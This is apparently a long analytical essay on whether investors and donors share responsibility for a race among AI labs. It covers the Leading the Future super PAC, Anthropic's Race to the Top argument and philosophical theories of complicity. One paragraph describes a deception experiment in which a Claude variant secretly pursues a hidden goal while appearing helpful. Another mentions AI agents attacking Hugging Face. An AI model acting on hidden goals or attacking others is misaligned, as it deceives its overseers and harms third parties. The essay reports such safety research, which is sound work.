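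Leading the Future had raised $125 million by the summer or autumn of 2026, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The firm a16z and its two founders gave more than $115 million to federal politics in the same election cycle, making them the largest known donors. But Latin Times' *Who Is Andreessen Horowitz, the Silicon Valley Powerhouse Outspending Musk and Soros* notes that this money covers cryptocurrency as well as AI, so one can't add the two figures or treat the second as spending against AI rules.

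The group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said it supported consumer protection and wanted "a smart national regulatory framework" that would create jobs and help America win the race against China. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the group's advertisements were designed to discuss subjects such as the economy and immigration, sometimes without mentioning AI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the group's aim more bluntly as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

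Leading the Future's first major target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. He had written a state law that requires developers of the most powerful AI systems to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Think Big, a committee funded mostly by Leading the Future, spent over $8 million against him. A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. One of its groups has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, although Anthropic has barred the use of at least some of its donations on elections. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores.

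Bores lost in June and said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general election races and had $34 million left, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. The super PAC had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

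The group's more ambitious choices did badly in the election. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. One of them, Senator Darline Graham, had received over $2 million in support. Dozens of the group's other candidates won, but most were already expected to. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* also reports that Brockman had backed out of a planned donation of another $25 million in September.

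These results make it doubtful that the spending has led to weaker rules so far. It may still have worked as a warning, because a legislator who sees what happened to Bores might drop a bill without the super PAC spending anything. Evidence of this would be bills that sponsors weakened or abandoned for fear of similar spending, which are harder to find than election results.

### Funding a race and opposing its limits

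An investor can fund AI labs without opposing limits on them, and vice versa. An investor who buys shares in a lab while supporting binding limits on all labs has contributed to the race but tried to make it safer. A campaigner who owns no AI shares may still help defeat those limits.

The replaceability defence is probably weaker for political spending than for investment in the labs' largest funding rounds. If a16z declined to buy shares in OpenAI, another fund would probably buy them. But if the firm and its founders stopped funding Leading the Future, other investors might not give tens of millions of dollars each, because a donor bears the whole cost of a campaign while every AI company benefits.

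Opposing a rule isn't wrong in itself. Fifty different state laws could be expensive for small companies and protect nobody, and a badly written law could help the largest labs by driving out their competitors. Bores's law would probably slow a lab only slightly, since it mainly requires planning and disclosure. Someone who opposes it in good faith, and says why, has done much less to intensify the race than someone who blocks a limit on dangerous training runs.

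A group that campaigns against state AI rules because it prefers a national law should be able to say what that law would require. If it supports a federal law with comparable safety duties, it objects to having many sets of rules. If it opposes state laws and every serious federal alternative, it is in practice asking for no limits, and its donors share responsibility for any harm those laws would have prevented.

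### The case for faster AI

Many investors think developing AI quickly is a moral good. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Khosla Ventures' *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence* named free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child as the benefits at stake. Marc Andreessen argued in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder".

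The argument against delay deserves to be taken seriously. About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent 1 percent of these deaths, each year of delay means 600,000 more deaths. A critic who wants to wait a year must believe that waiting would do at least as much good. It would if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by about 1 in 13,500, counting only people alive today. Many people who worry about AI think a year of preparation could reduce the risk by far more than that, while many investors think it would achieve nothing.

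However, delaying the most powerful new systems needn't delay every medical use of AI, because hospitals and drug companies can keep using the models they already have. An investor also can't easily combine this argument with the replaceability defence, because if other funds would have supplied the same money at the same time, the investor has brought forward neither the danger nor the cures.

Investors can also point out that funding AI companies is legal and that fund managers owe a duty to the clients whose money they manage. A manager who quietly gave up returns for a personal cause would be breaking a promise to those clients. But the duty applies only within their agreement, and the manager could have offered a fund that limited risk to outsiders. Delaware, where many American funds are registered, lets limited partnerships restrict or remove these duties by contract. A promise to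 a client also doesn't justify endangering other people, just as a delivery company's promise to arrive by noon doesn't excuse driving dangerously through a town.

The duty to clients is an even weaker defence of political donations that a16z's founders make with their own money. They could reply that they believe in the cause, which is a good reason to donate, but then they must defend the cause on its merits.

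Finally, the investors argue that governments, not fund managers, should decide how much risk society accepts. This is reasonable, because voters can remove a government but not an investor. A law also binds every competitor, while one fund's refusal to invest may achieve nothing. But an investor who relies on this argument has a special reason not to obstruct the government's attempts to set limits. Andreessen and Horowitz are entitled to argue about which limits are sensible, but they can't consistently leave safety to legislators while paying to defeat the ones who try to provide it, unless they support some workable alternative.

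### Human rights due diligence

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, call on companies to do more than obey the law. They aren't legally binding, but they are the most widely accepted standard for what companies owe to people their business may harm. A company should avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses. It should also try to prevent harms directly linked to its business relationships, even if it didn't contribute to them. This second duty matters for a fund whose money other investors could have fully replaced.

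To meet the standard, a fund would have to look for possible harms before it invests, act on what it finds, check whether its actions worked, and tell the public what it did. It should address the most severe and irreversible harms first. A small shareholder doesn't have to control a lab, but it should use whatever leverage it has, try to gain more if that isn't enough, and consider selling its stake if it can't gain more. The commentary on the principles adds that companies shouldn't undermine governments' ability to protect human rights. A campaign to frighten legislators away from any safety law might do that, though ordinary lobbying needn't.

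Few venture firms seem to come close to meeting the standard. In *Risky Business* (2021), Amnesty International examined the 50 largest venture firms and three startup accelerators and found only one whose procedures might meet it. In 2023, Amnesty and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre looked at two accelerators and ten large venture funds that were investing in generative AI. Only one of the 12 said it checked for human rights problems when deciding whether to invest.

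Both studies relied largely on what firms published or told researchers, so some firms may do more in private. But because the standard includes public reporting, a firm that keeps its checks secret still falls short. The findings are also several years old and don't show what Thrive, for example, asked OpenAI about safety before the 2024 round.

The principles were written with more familiar abuses in mind, such as forced labour and unlawful surveillance, and they give little guidance on a small chance of an enormous accident. A fund could still ask which test results would make a lab postpone a launch, who could overrule that decision, and whether outside experts may check the results. It could then make part of its investment depend on the answers. A small fund competing for a place in a round might lose the deal by asking. Thrive and SoftBank have less reason to claim they lack leverage,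 since they led rounds in which billions of dollars depended on a change to OpenAI's corporate structure.

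## Whether backing a safety-minded lab made the race safer

Safety-motivated funders can argue that powerful AI was coming anyway, so it was better to have a careful lab near the front than to leave the lead to careless ones. Amazon or an ordinary venture fund can't easily make this better-actor argument. The argument holds only if the funder's money made a difference. A funder who thinks Anthropic would have raised as much elsewhere and behaved the same way can't take credit for its good conduct.

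Dario Amodei makes the case for the company itself. As Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains, he believes the risks depend heavily on how people build AI. A company that builds it carefully, and induces other companies to do the same, could therefore leave the world safer than if the company had never existed. He calls this inducement a "Race to the Top". The argument has several steps, and any of them could fail:

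- The lab has to stay competitive without making its rivals go much faster.
- Rivals have to copy its precautions, which must be strong enough to matter and must last once they become expensive.
- Its safety research has to depend on having powerful models of its own, and produce results that nobody else would have reached as soon.
- Governments have to listen to the lab, and it has to ask them for rules that would restrain it too.

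The premise that powerful AI was coming anyway is stronger for 2021 than for 2015. By 2021 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had shown what larger models could do, and Google had the means to follow. But Amodei and several other Anthropic founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, so they had helped create the situation that seemed to call for a careful competitor. Most of their investors had played no part in creating it, but Moskovitz had, since his money helped fund OpenAI in those years.

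### An example with five labs

Suppose four careless labs are racing to build the first AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Each is equally likely to finish first, and the lab that does has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Then a careful lab joins the race. It is as likely to finish first as any of the others, but would have only a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it did.

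| Situation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Four careless labs | 10 percent |
| The careful lab joins and the others carry on as before | 9 percent |
| The careful lab joins, and the extra competition makes every lab a fifth more dangerous | 10.8 percent |
| The same, but rivals also copy precautions that lower their own risk from 10 to 8 percent before the effect of competition | 8.9 percent |

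The careful lab's own conduct lowers the risk by only one percentage point, because the lab probably won't be first. If its arrival makes every lab more than about 11 percent more dangerous, it does more harm than good. If rivals copy its precautions, that threshold rises to about 35 percent. These numbers are invented, but unless the careful lab is far ahead, a funder's case depends more on how the lab changes its rivals than on the lab's own conduct.

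The example also shows why people who accept the argument tend to want their lab in the lead. If the careful lab were certain to be first, the risk would be 6 percent even with the extra competition.

### What Anthropic promised about the frontier

In March 2023 Anthropic wrote publicly that it had to make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technologies. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for research before releasing it.

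In private, Amodei seems to have gone further. Moskovitz reportedly came away from talking to him believing that Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier. The essayist Gwern Branwen recalled getting a similar impression from a conversation in October 2022, that Anthropic would build models as powerful as anyone's for research but release only second-best ones, so that it wouldn't push competitors to respond. Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, reportedly understood the policy the same way.

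In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said pushed the frontier. When people later asked Anthropic employees about the earlier understanding, some replied that it had been a strategy at the time and never an explicit commitment. No written promise to investors has come to light, and most of the evidence is critics repeating what they or others remember.

Three people are unlikely to have imagined the same policy independently, so Amodei probably described something like it. Whether he presented it as a plan or a promise matters a great deal for judging him, but less for judging his funders, who could have asked for a written promise before they paid.

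Amodei acknowledges that the Race to the Top works better for a leading company, but also that being ahead "also accelerates the field". After reading Anthropic's registration statement, Mowshowitz concluded that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable versions of themselves. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. A company has to give prospective shareholders a reason to expect success, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic also understated how much it would sacrifice for safety. Even so, its present plan to win by automating AI research is close to the opposite of what Moskovitz thought he was supporting.

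Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he said both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. This is one person's judgement, but few people have worked at both companies.

### Whether rivals copied its standards

Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) says the company promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, even if competitors went ahead. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. These frameworks are probably the best example of rivals copying Anthropic, although the British government had also asked the leading labs for such policies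 before its AI safety summit in November 2023.

Amodei thinks much of the copying happens through recruitment. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they'd fit in at Anthropic, which could give rivals a false impression of what matters to recruits. He still expects the effects to be good in most cases.

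Embedded evaluators are a more recent test case. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. OpenAI has since announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. The timing suggests that Anthropic helped bring this about, but OpenAI also had its own reason, because a swarm of its AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

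Companies can also follow each other in weakening safety commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, and the faster pace encourages companies to weaken their commitments further. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that gradually dropped bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. It isn't clear who influenced whom, since they all faced the same competition and customers. Still, funders who credit Anthropic with raising its rivals' standards also have to consider whether Anthropic made it easier for those rivals to lower them.

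### Research that needs powerful models

Anthropic has long argued that some safety research requires advanced models. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described one such project. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was building a version of Claude that would secretly try to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible while appearing to do what users asked. His team then wanted to test whether standard training would remove the deception. If it didn't, other labs would know not to rely on that training either.

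A university without a powerful model could run only a weaker version of this experiment. But OpenAI and Google also had powerful models and safety researchers, so the research supports the funders' case only if those companies would have done less of it or published it later.

In September 2026, Amodei argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying alignment in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he's right, having a safety-minded lab near the frontier in 2023 was also less useful for research than its funders hoped, which weakens the case for backing one that early. He could reply that Anthropic had to exist then to study the far more revealing models of 2026.

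### Refusals that cost money

A company shows that it takes safety seriously by giving something up. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from general release because the model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #163* that Anthropic instead gave cybersecurity companies access so that they could repair the flaws first. Amodei has also pointed to strict filtering of biological information, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a clash with the Department of War over military uses. Mowshowitz examined Amodei's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and agreed that the company had given up a lot, but he thought other considerations had forced several of the choices.

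On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him describing this as a very substantial delay in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. For a lab three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would be almost half of its lead. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company has also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety work.

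The delay is a counterexample to Mowshowitz's October reading of the registration statement, that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. The counterexample is limited because Anthropic chose the length of the delay and could make up some of the lost time with more computing power. The dropped commitment covered the harder case, in which a lab can't yet make a system safe and has to wait until it can.

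The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin has drawn up an opposing list, which Mowshowitz reproduces. It includes $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, a chip design team, and a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei regards most of the commercial items as ordinary for an AI company. That's reasonable, but the funders were trying to avoid an ordinary competitor. The remark about second place is stronger than Amodei's view, since he says the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

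Independent graders tend to agree that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Anthropic ranked first of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, with a C+, and led five of the six categories. OpenAI led the other, risk assessment. The ranking supports the claim that Anthropic is better than its rivals, but a C+ does not show that it is good enough.

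### Standing with governments

A lab at the frontier can tell officials what its models do and propose rules it knows are workable. Amodei has testified before the Senate, and his November essay outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. A White House accord that six technology companies signed in September also recommended steps similar to embedded evaluation.

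However, Anthropic's expertise didn't protect it from political attack. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused its co-founder Jack Clark of frightening people to obtain favourable regulation. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought that Clark and Amodei were sincere. The Center for AI Safety has separately accused Anthropic of trying to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. A company can have good reasons for wanting to amend a bill, so a funder who counts Anthropic's political influence as a benefit has to look at which amendments it sought as well as which laws it eventually supported.

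Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill shows the difficulty. Mowshowitz judged it stronger than a rival proposal in some respects and weaker in others. He didn't think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei's November essay opposes broadly overriding state law, so the company may have changed its position after criticism.

A safety-minded lab may also make building dangerous AI seem more acceptable. In a debate with Rob Miles, the commentator Liron Shapira argued that if even Anthropic builds it, anyone may do so. Miles thought Anthropic was well placed to deal with the problem but should tell governments that it would be better if nobody were advancing towards superintelligence.

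### Moskovitz, the coalition and Zarkesh

Moskovitz had already written in several social media posts that he worried Anthropic, and AI in general, was advancing too quickly for society to control. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the New York Times published a statement in which he said that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested in the company "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and every other frontier company should slow down. The article, reproduced in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, adds that the couple had moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it.

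His statement is good evidence of what he had hoped for, and it matches what he reportedly believed about Anthropic's early policy. But he didn't say investing had been a mistake. Someone could think Anthropic should slow down and still believe the race would be worse without it.

The day before, the Center for AI Safety had published a short statement saying "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 signatories, including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it might escape human control, weakening its own safety pledges, and lobbying for rules that served its interests. Anthropic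 didn't immediately reply to The National's request for comment.

The factual charges about self-improvement and the dropped pledge are largely correct. The list of names is weaker evidence about the funders' bet than it seems, because the signatories disagree about the pace of AI. Guillaume Verdon, for example, is a well-known advocate of faster AI development, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded a competitor, xAI. The better-actor argument requires only that Anthropic be safer than whoever would have taken its place, and Tegmark's own institute ranked Anthropic first four months before he signed.

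Shaya Zarkesh criticizes the argument itself. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, on 26 November. Zarkesh (2026) writes that he no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. He still believes that the company was founded sincerely and that Amodei cares about the world. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing the frontier as desirable.

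He attributes this to the belief that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good. If that's true, keeping Anthropic ahead is an altruistic goal, and compromising on safety to stay ahead becomes easier to justify. He was disturbed by how much it took for the company to make a decision that might leave it behind.

Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic's distrust of its rivals has made them harder to influence. According to IT之家's summary of his letter, *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, he argues that it's difficult to lead by example after alienating the people you want to follow you. He also praised Anthropic's research and the sacrifices it had made for safety. His account of the company's culture is first-hand, but like everyone else he has to guess what OpenAI and Google would have done without Anthropic.

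### The missing comparison

Without Anthropic, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it either more careful or faster. With one fewer rival, OpenAI might have tested its models for longer or used its lead to take bigger risks. Another group might have started a similar company with less interest in safety. Critics tend to compare the present with a world in which nobody took Anthropic's place, and defenders compare it with one in which somebody worse did, but nobody can observe either world.

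In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Olson calls Anthropic's reasoning "unfalsifiable circular logic". She's right about the overall comparison, but researchers can check some of the individual steps. If OpenAI or Google postpones a training run after Anthropic's six-week delay, and internal messages show that Anthropic's decision was the reason, that would be strong evidence for the Race to the Top. If they use the six weeks to catch up, that would be evidence against it.

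The reasoning becomes circular if every result counts in its favour. A defender can say that Anthropic's example is working when OpenAI adopts a precaution, and that Anthropic must stay ahead when OpenAI behaves recklessly. *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026) reports that Zarkesh sees a similar habit inside Anthropic. When OpenAI published data on how its models were improving, he thought Anthropic was inclined to see this as a competitive tactic rather than an attempt to cooperate.

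### What a funder's justification needs

A funder can't prove that the race is safer with Anthropic in it, so it's fairer to ask whether the funder could reasonably expect that when paying. An investor in 2021 could point to founders who had left OpenAI partly over safety and who said they would concentrate on research. An investor in November 2026 knew that Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment and planned to automate its own research. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun, who wrote that the company would spend the proceeds on "more compute to reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals do". Someone who bought shares from the company then can still argue that it is more careful than its competitors, but can't rely on the expectations investors had in 2021.

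The funder must also be willing to withdraw support if the expectation turns out to be wrong. Otherwise, the argument that a careful lab is better than a careless one would justify supporting Anthropic however careless it became, as long as another lab was worse. A funder can't take back money already spent, but it can refuse to invest again, ask the company to explain itself, or publicly withdraw an endorsement that once helped the company recruit.

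It helps to decide in advance what would count as failure, as Open Philanthropy tried to do with its review questions for OpenAI. For someone who believed in 2021 that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier, the obvious sign of failure was Anthropic releasing a model more capable than any competitor's. By its own account, Anthropic did so in March 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their shares into the nonprofit about a year later, which ended their chance of personal profit but did not slow the company down.

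## When financing a harm makes the funder a party to it

Complicity is responsibility for someone else's wrong that comes from contributing to it or joining in. If complicity requires making a difference, a funder is not responsible for what the lab did next when others would have replaced the money. But the funder may still share the blame if joining in is enough, even though the race would have gone the same way without them.

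### A wrong to be party to

Nobody can be an accomplice to something permissible. Someone who drives a friend to the bank to deposit a cheque has helped him but done nothing wrong. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, argue that the badness of helping comes from the badness of what the other person does with the help. So if the labs do nothing wrong by racing, their funders are not accomplices, however much money they provided.

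A lab may be right that its rivals won't wait and that holding back would only give them the lead. If that justifies racing, it clears the funder too. But if the lab only has an excuse, the funder can still be to blame. Lepora and Goodin describe a man called Sam who makes Jim kill a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim has an excuse, but the killing was still wrong, and Sam is more to blame for it than Jim. Similarly, if a partner's contract left a lab to choose between a hasty launch and bankruptcy, the lab's excuse wouldn't protect the partner.

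It's also possible that each lab is justified in hurrying, given what the others do, even though together they impose a risk that nobody could justify. The wrong would then belong to the labs as a group, and funders could be party to it only if a group can do wrong when none of its members does. The theories below are worth comparing only if racing is wrong in one of these senses, so the rest of this discussion assumes it is.

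### Joining in without making a difference

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that people who intentionally take part in what others do are responsible for it, however little difference their own part makes. As he writes in *Complicity, Conspiracy, and Shareholder Liability* (2000), "Participation means implication." He wanted to close a gap in ordinary thinking about blame, because if people are responsible only for the difference they make, nobody is responsible for the firebombing of Dresden in 1945. Hundreds of planes took part, and any one crew could say that the firestorm would have been just as bad without them.

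Smith (2014) explains in *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?* that to take part in a collective project, people must think of themselves as doing their part in it, and their ideas of the project must overlap enough to give them a common goal. They needn't care about the goal, so an employee who works only for her salary still takes part in her company's business.

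Smith also imagines two men who agree to paint a house, one of whom secretly buys stolen paint. On some theories of joint action, the other man has no part in the theft, because he wouldn't have joined if he had known. Kutz considers him tainted, because people who extend their powers by working with others take a risk on what the others will do. Moskovitz, who helped fund Anthropic and reportedly believed that it wouldn't advance the frontier, is in a similar position. On Kutz's view, he is still a participant in the project despite his mistake about the company's plans.

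In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) extends the argument to help that turns out to be unnecessary. Someone who gives a burglar a second set of tools in case the first breaks, or offers money in case the burglary costs more than expected, is still an accomplice if the burglar needs neither. In an Alabama case of 1894, a judge named Tally told a telegraph operator not to deliver a warning to a man his brothers-in-law wanted to kill. They killed the man, and nobody could show that the warning would have saved him. The court thought it enough that Tally had taken away a single chance of survival. Kutz agrees that Tally was complicit but denies that he necessarily caused the death. In Kutz's view, an accomplice's help only has to be of a kind that could have contributed to the harm.

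This matters for funders because much of their support is held in reserve. For example, the pledges that OpenAI's first backers never paid may still have made the project look safer to join. Kutz also counts encouragement, even of people who have already decided to act. His main example is the US government lawyers who defended abusive interrogations after 2001. The abuse might well have happened without them, but when asked for their opinion, they answered "good idea, boss" instead of "wait a minute". Funding a company is hardly comparable with defending torture, but an investor who lends a lab a respected name also encourages it, and that encouragement can count even if it doesn't change the outcome.

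Kutz's theory turns on whether funders intentionally joined in, so its answer about safety-motivated funders depends on how one describes the project. Open Philanthropy meant to take part in OpenAI's work, but it would deny that it meant to take part in a race. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would widen Kutz's principle to cover people who take part knowingly, whatever they intend. A donor who expected the lab to race would then be complicit even if they gave money in the hope of restraining it.

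### Complicity by degrees

Lepora and Goodin set a different minimum. They require a voluntary act that contributes to the wrong, by someone who knows that it contributes and that the thing is wrong, or whose ignorance is their own fault. The contribution need only be potential, so a back-up assassin is complicit even if the first assassin's shot is fatal. Above this minimum, blame comes in degrees. An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula as:

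blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility covers how freely the person acted and what they knew or should have known. It multiplies both terms, so someone who acted under duress bears no blame. A funder who wanted to make AI safer may share no purpose with a reckless lab. That removes the second term but leaves the first, so good intentions reduce the blame but don't eliminate it.

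The size of a contribution depends partly on what Lepora and Goodin call centrality, which is the probability-weighted share of the possible ways the wrong could come about in which the person's act is necessary. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a venture fund would replace its money, a 20 percent chance that a technology company would, and a 10 percent chance that nobody would. If the lab needs the money in order to race, the funder's act is necessary only in the last case, so its centrality is about 0.1. The replaceability defence removes most of the blame but not all of it. Learning later that a replacement was certain would not change this result, because the formula uses what the funder could have expected when it paid.

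A donor also bears less responsibility when many other people's choices lie between the grant and the harm, as they do between a grant in 2017 and any product launch in 2023. But the donor bears more when the act is hard to reverse, and a lab is hard to close once it has grown. The formula can't produce an actual number, since badness and shared purpose have no units, but it is useful for finding out which factor two people disagree about.

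Lepora and Goodin also think complicity can be the right choice. They discuss the Rwandan refugee camps of 1994, where aid organisations fed large numbers of people, including many who had carried out the genocide and now controlled the camps. The aid strengthened the killers and kept other refugees alive. On their view, an organisation that stayed may have acted rightly but should still count its help to the killers as a wrong. They object to people who deny any wrong "on the grounds that your own intentions are pure". A funder who backed Anthropic as the lesser evil could accept this view and still say joining the race was worth it.

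### The moral force of "someone else would have paid"

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that complicity requires making a causal difference. He finds it puzzling that a wrong could come about through someone who had no effect on it. In his view, accomplices affect the wrong through another person. For example, someone who lends a burglar a ladder changes what the burglar does.

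This seems to clear every fully replaceable funder. But as Kutz reports, Gardner thinks an accomplice makes a difference even when a similar crime would have happened anyway, because a crime committed with his help replaces one committed without it. A funder whose $10 million paid for a particular set of servers would make a difference in this sense. Kutz answers that this standard is too easy to meet. Someone who gives a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of a green one also replaces one crime with another, but contributes nothing to the killing.

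Money is clearly more of a contribution than a shirt, so the two assassins are a more useful comparison. If the first shoots the victim while the second waits in case the gun jams, nobody would excuse the first because the second was ready. A funder who pays is in the first assassin's position, and the investors who would have stepped in are the back-ups. Because the lab spent this funder's money, the defence that others would have paid shows at most that the outcome didn't depend on this funder.

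Comparing funders to an assassin is unfair in one respect, since an assassin wants the victim dead and does the killing himself. When someone's purpose is decent, it seems more relevant that the bad outcome would have happened anyway. A doctor might reasonably take a job at a brutal prison if the prison would otherwise hire a worse doctor. If somebody else would have paid, that is therefore better evidence that the funder was justified in paying than that the funder took no part. To justify paying, the funder also needs to point to some good that came from it. An investor who only wanted a return can't do that as easily as a donor who got a board seat and used it to argue for caution.

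### Small parts of a large harm

Philosophers have long debated harms that many people cause together. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small for them to notice. Together, the torturers cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He identified the group responsible as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

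Suppose again that a lab needs $10 million from each of ten investors and has fifteen to choose from, so any six refusals would leave it short. Each of the ten who paid belongs to a group of six that could have stopped the lab, so none can escape blame by pointing to the others. But some of those groups include investors who never paid. And if venture funds had plenty of money for Anthropic, as Tallinn believes, then even the smallest group that could have stopped the company includes much of the venture industry. It would be odd to blame Tallinn for belonging to a group whose members mostly did nothing.

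Shelly Kagan argued in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that expected consequences can explain what is wrong in such cases. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. A customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, so each purchase adds one chicken on average. For the fifteen investors, the result depends heavily on how likely the others are to refuse. Assume the lab can start only if it raises the full $100 million, and each of the other fourteen investors independently has a one in three chance of refusing. The chance that exactly five refuse is then 21 percent, and in that case the last investor decides whether the lab starts. That investor's expected contribution is $21 million, about twice what they pay. If the others each have only a one in twenty chance of refusing, the chance that exactly five refuse falls to 0.04 percent and the expected contribution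 to about $39,000.

Julia Nefsky objected that the averages needn't work out as they do in the butcher's case, because people sometimes have good reason to think they are nowhere near the point at which one more act matters. In *How you can help, without making a difference* (2017), she explained another way their acts could still count. An act can help bring about a result even if the result doesn't depend on it, provided that, when the person acts, the result could still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way.

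Nefsky's test suits funding well because it separates early money from late money without requiring anyone to know exactly what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI was short of cash in 2018, so a donor who gave money then was helping. Someone who buys a few shares from another holder on the stock exchange almost certainly isn't. However, the word "could" in the test doesn't specify how likely failure must be. If a remote possibility is enough, nearly every investor in a new round has helped, and if the possibility must be substantial, the test needs a threshold.

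### Four funders compared

The table applies the theories to four kinds of funder, assuming that racing is wrong and that the funder could have known this. The causal column uses the strict test, which counts a contribution only if the harm would have been smaller or later without it.

| Funder | Kutz | Lepora and Goodin | Strict causal test | Nefsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety donor to a young lab | Party to the lab's work, but arguably not to racing | Some blame for contributing, little or none for shared purpose | To blame if the lab would otherwise have slowed down | Helped, if the lab could have run short |
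| Venture fund in a large late round | Party to the race if it backs the lab to win | More blame for shared purpose, less for contribution | Mostly clear for the cash, less so for conditions it set | Helped, if the round could have failed |
| Strategic partner | Party to the race through its contracts as well as its shares | High contribution, because few companies can supply the computing power | To blame where its capacity or pressure brought a system forward | Helped, if the lab could have lacked capacity |
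| Holder of an index fund | Owes a share of any repair but isn't to blame | Almost none | None | Almost certainly didn't help |

The theories lead to mostly the same judgment of the index fund and the strategic partner, but they differ on whether the safety donor or the venture fund is worse. The donor may be worse on the causal test, because a young lab has fewer other sources of money. The venture fund is worse if purpose matters more, because it gains from speed.

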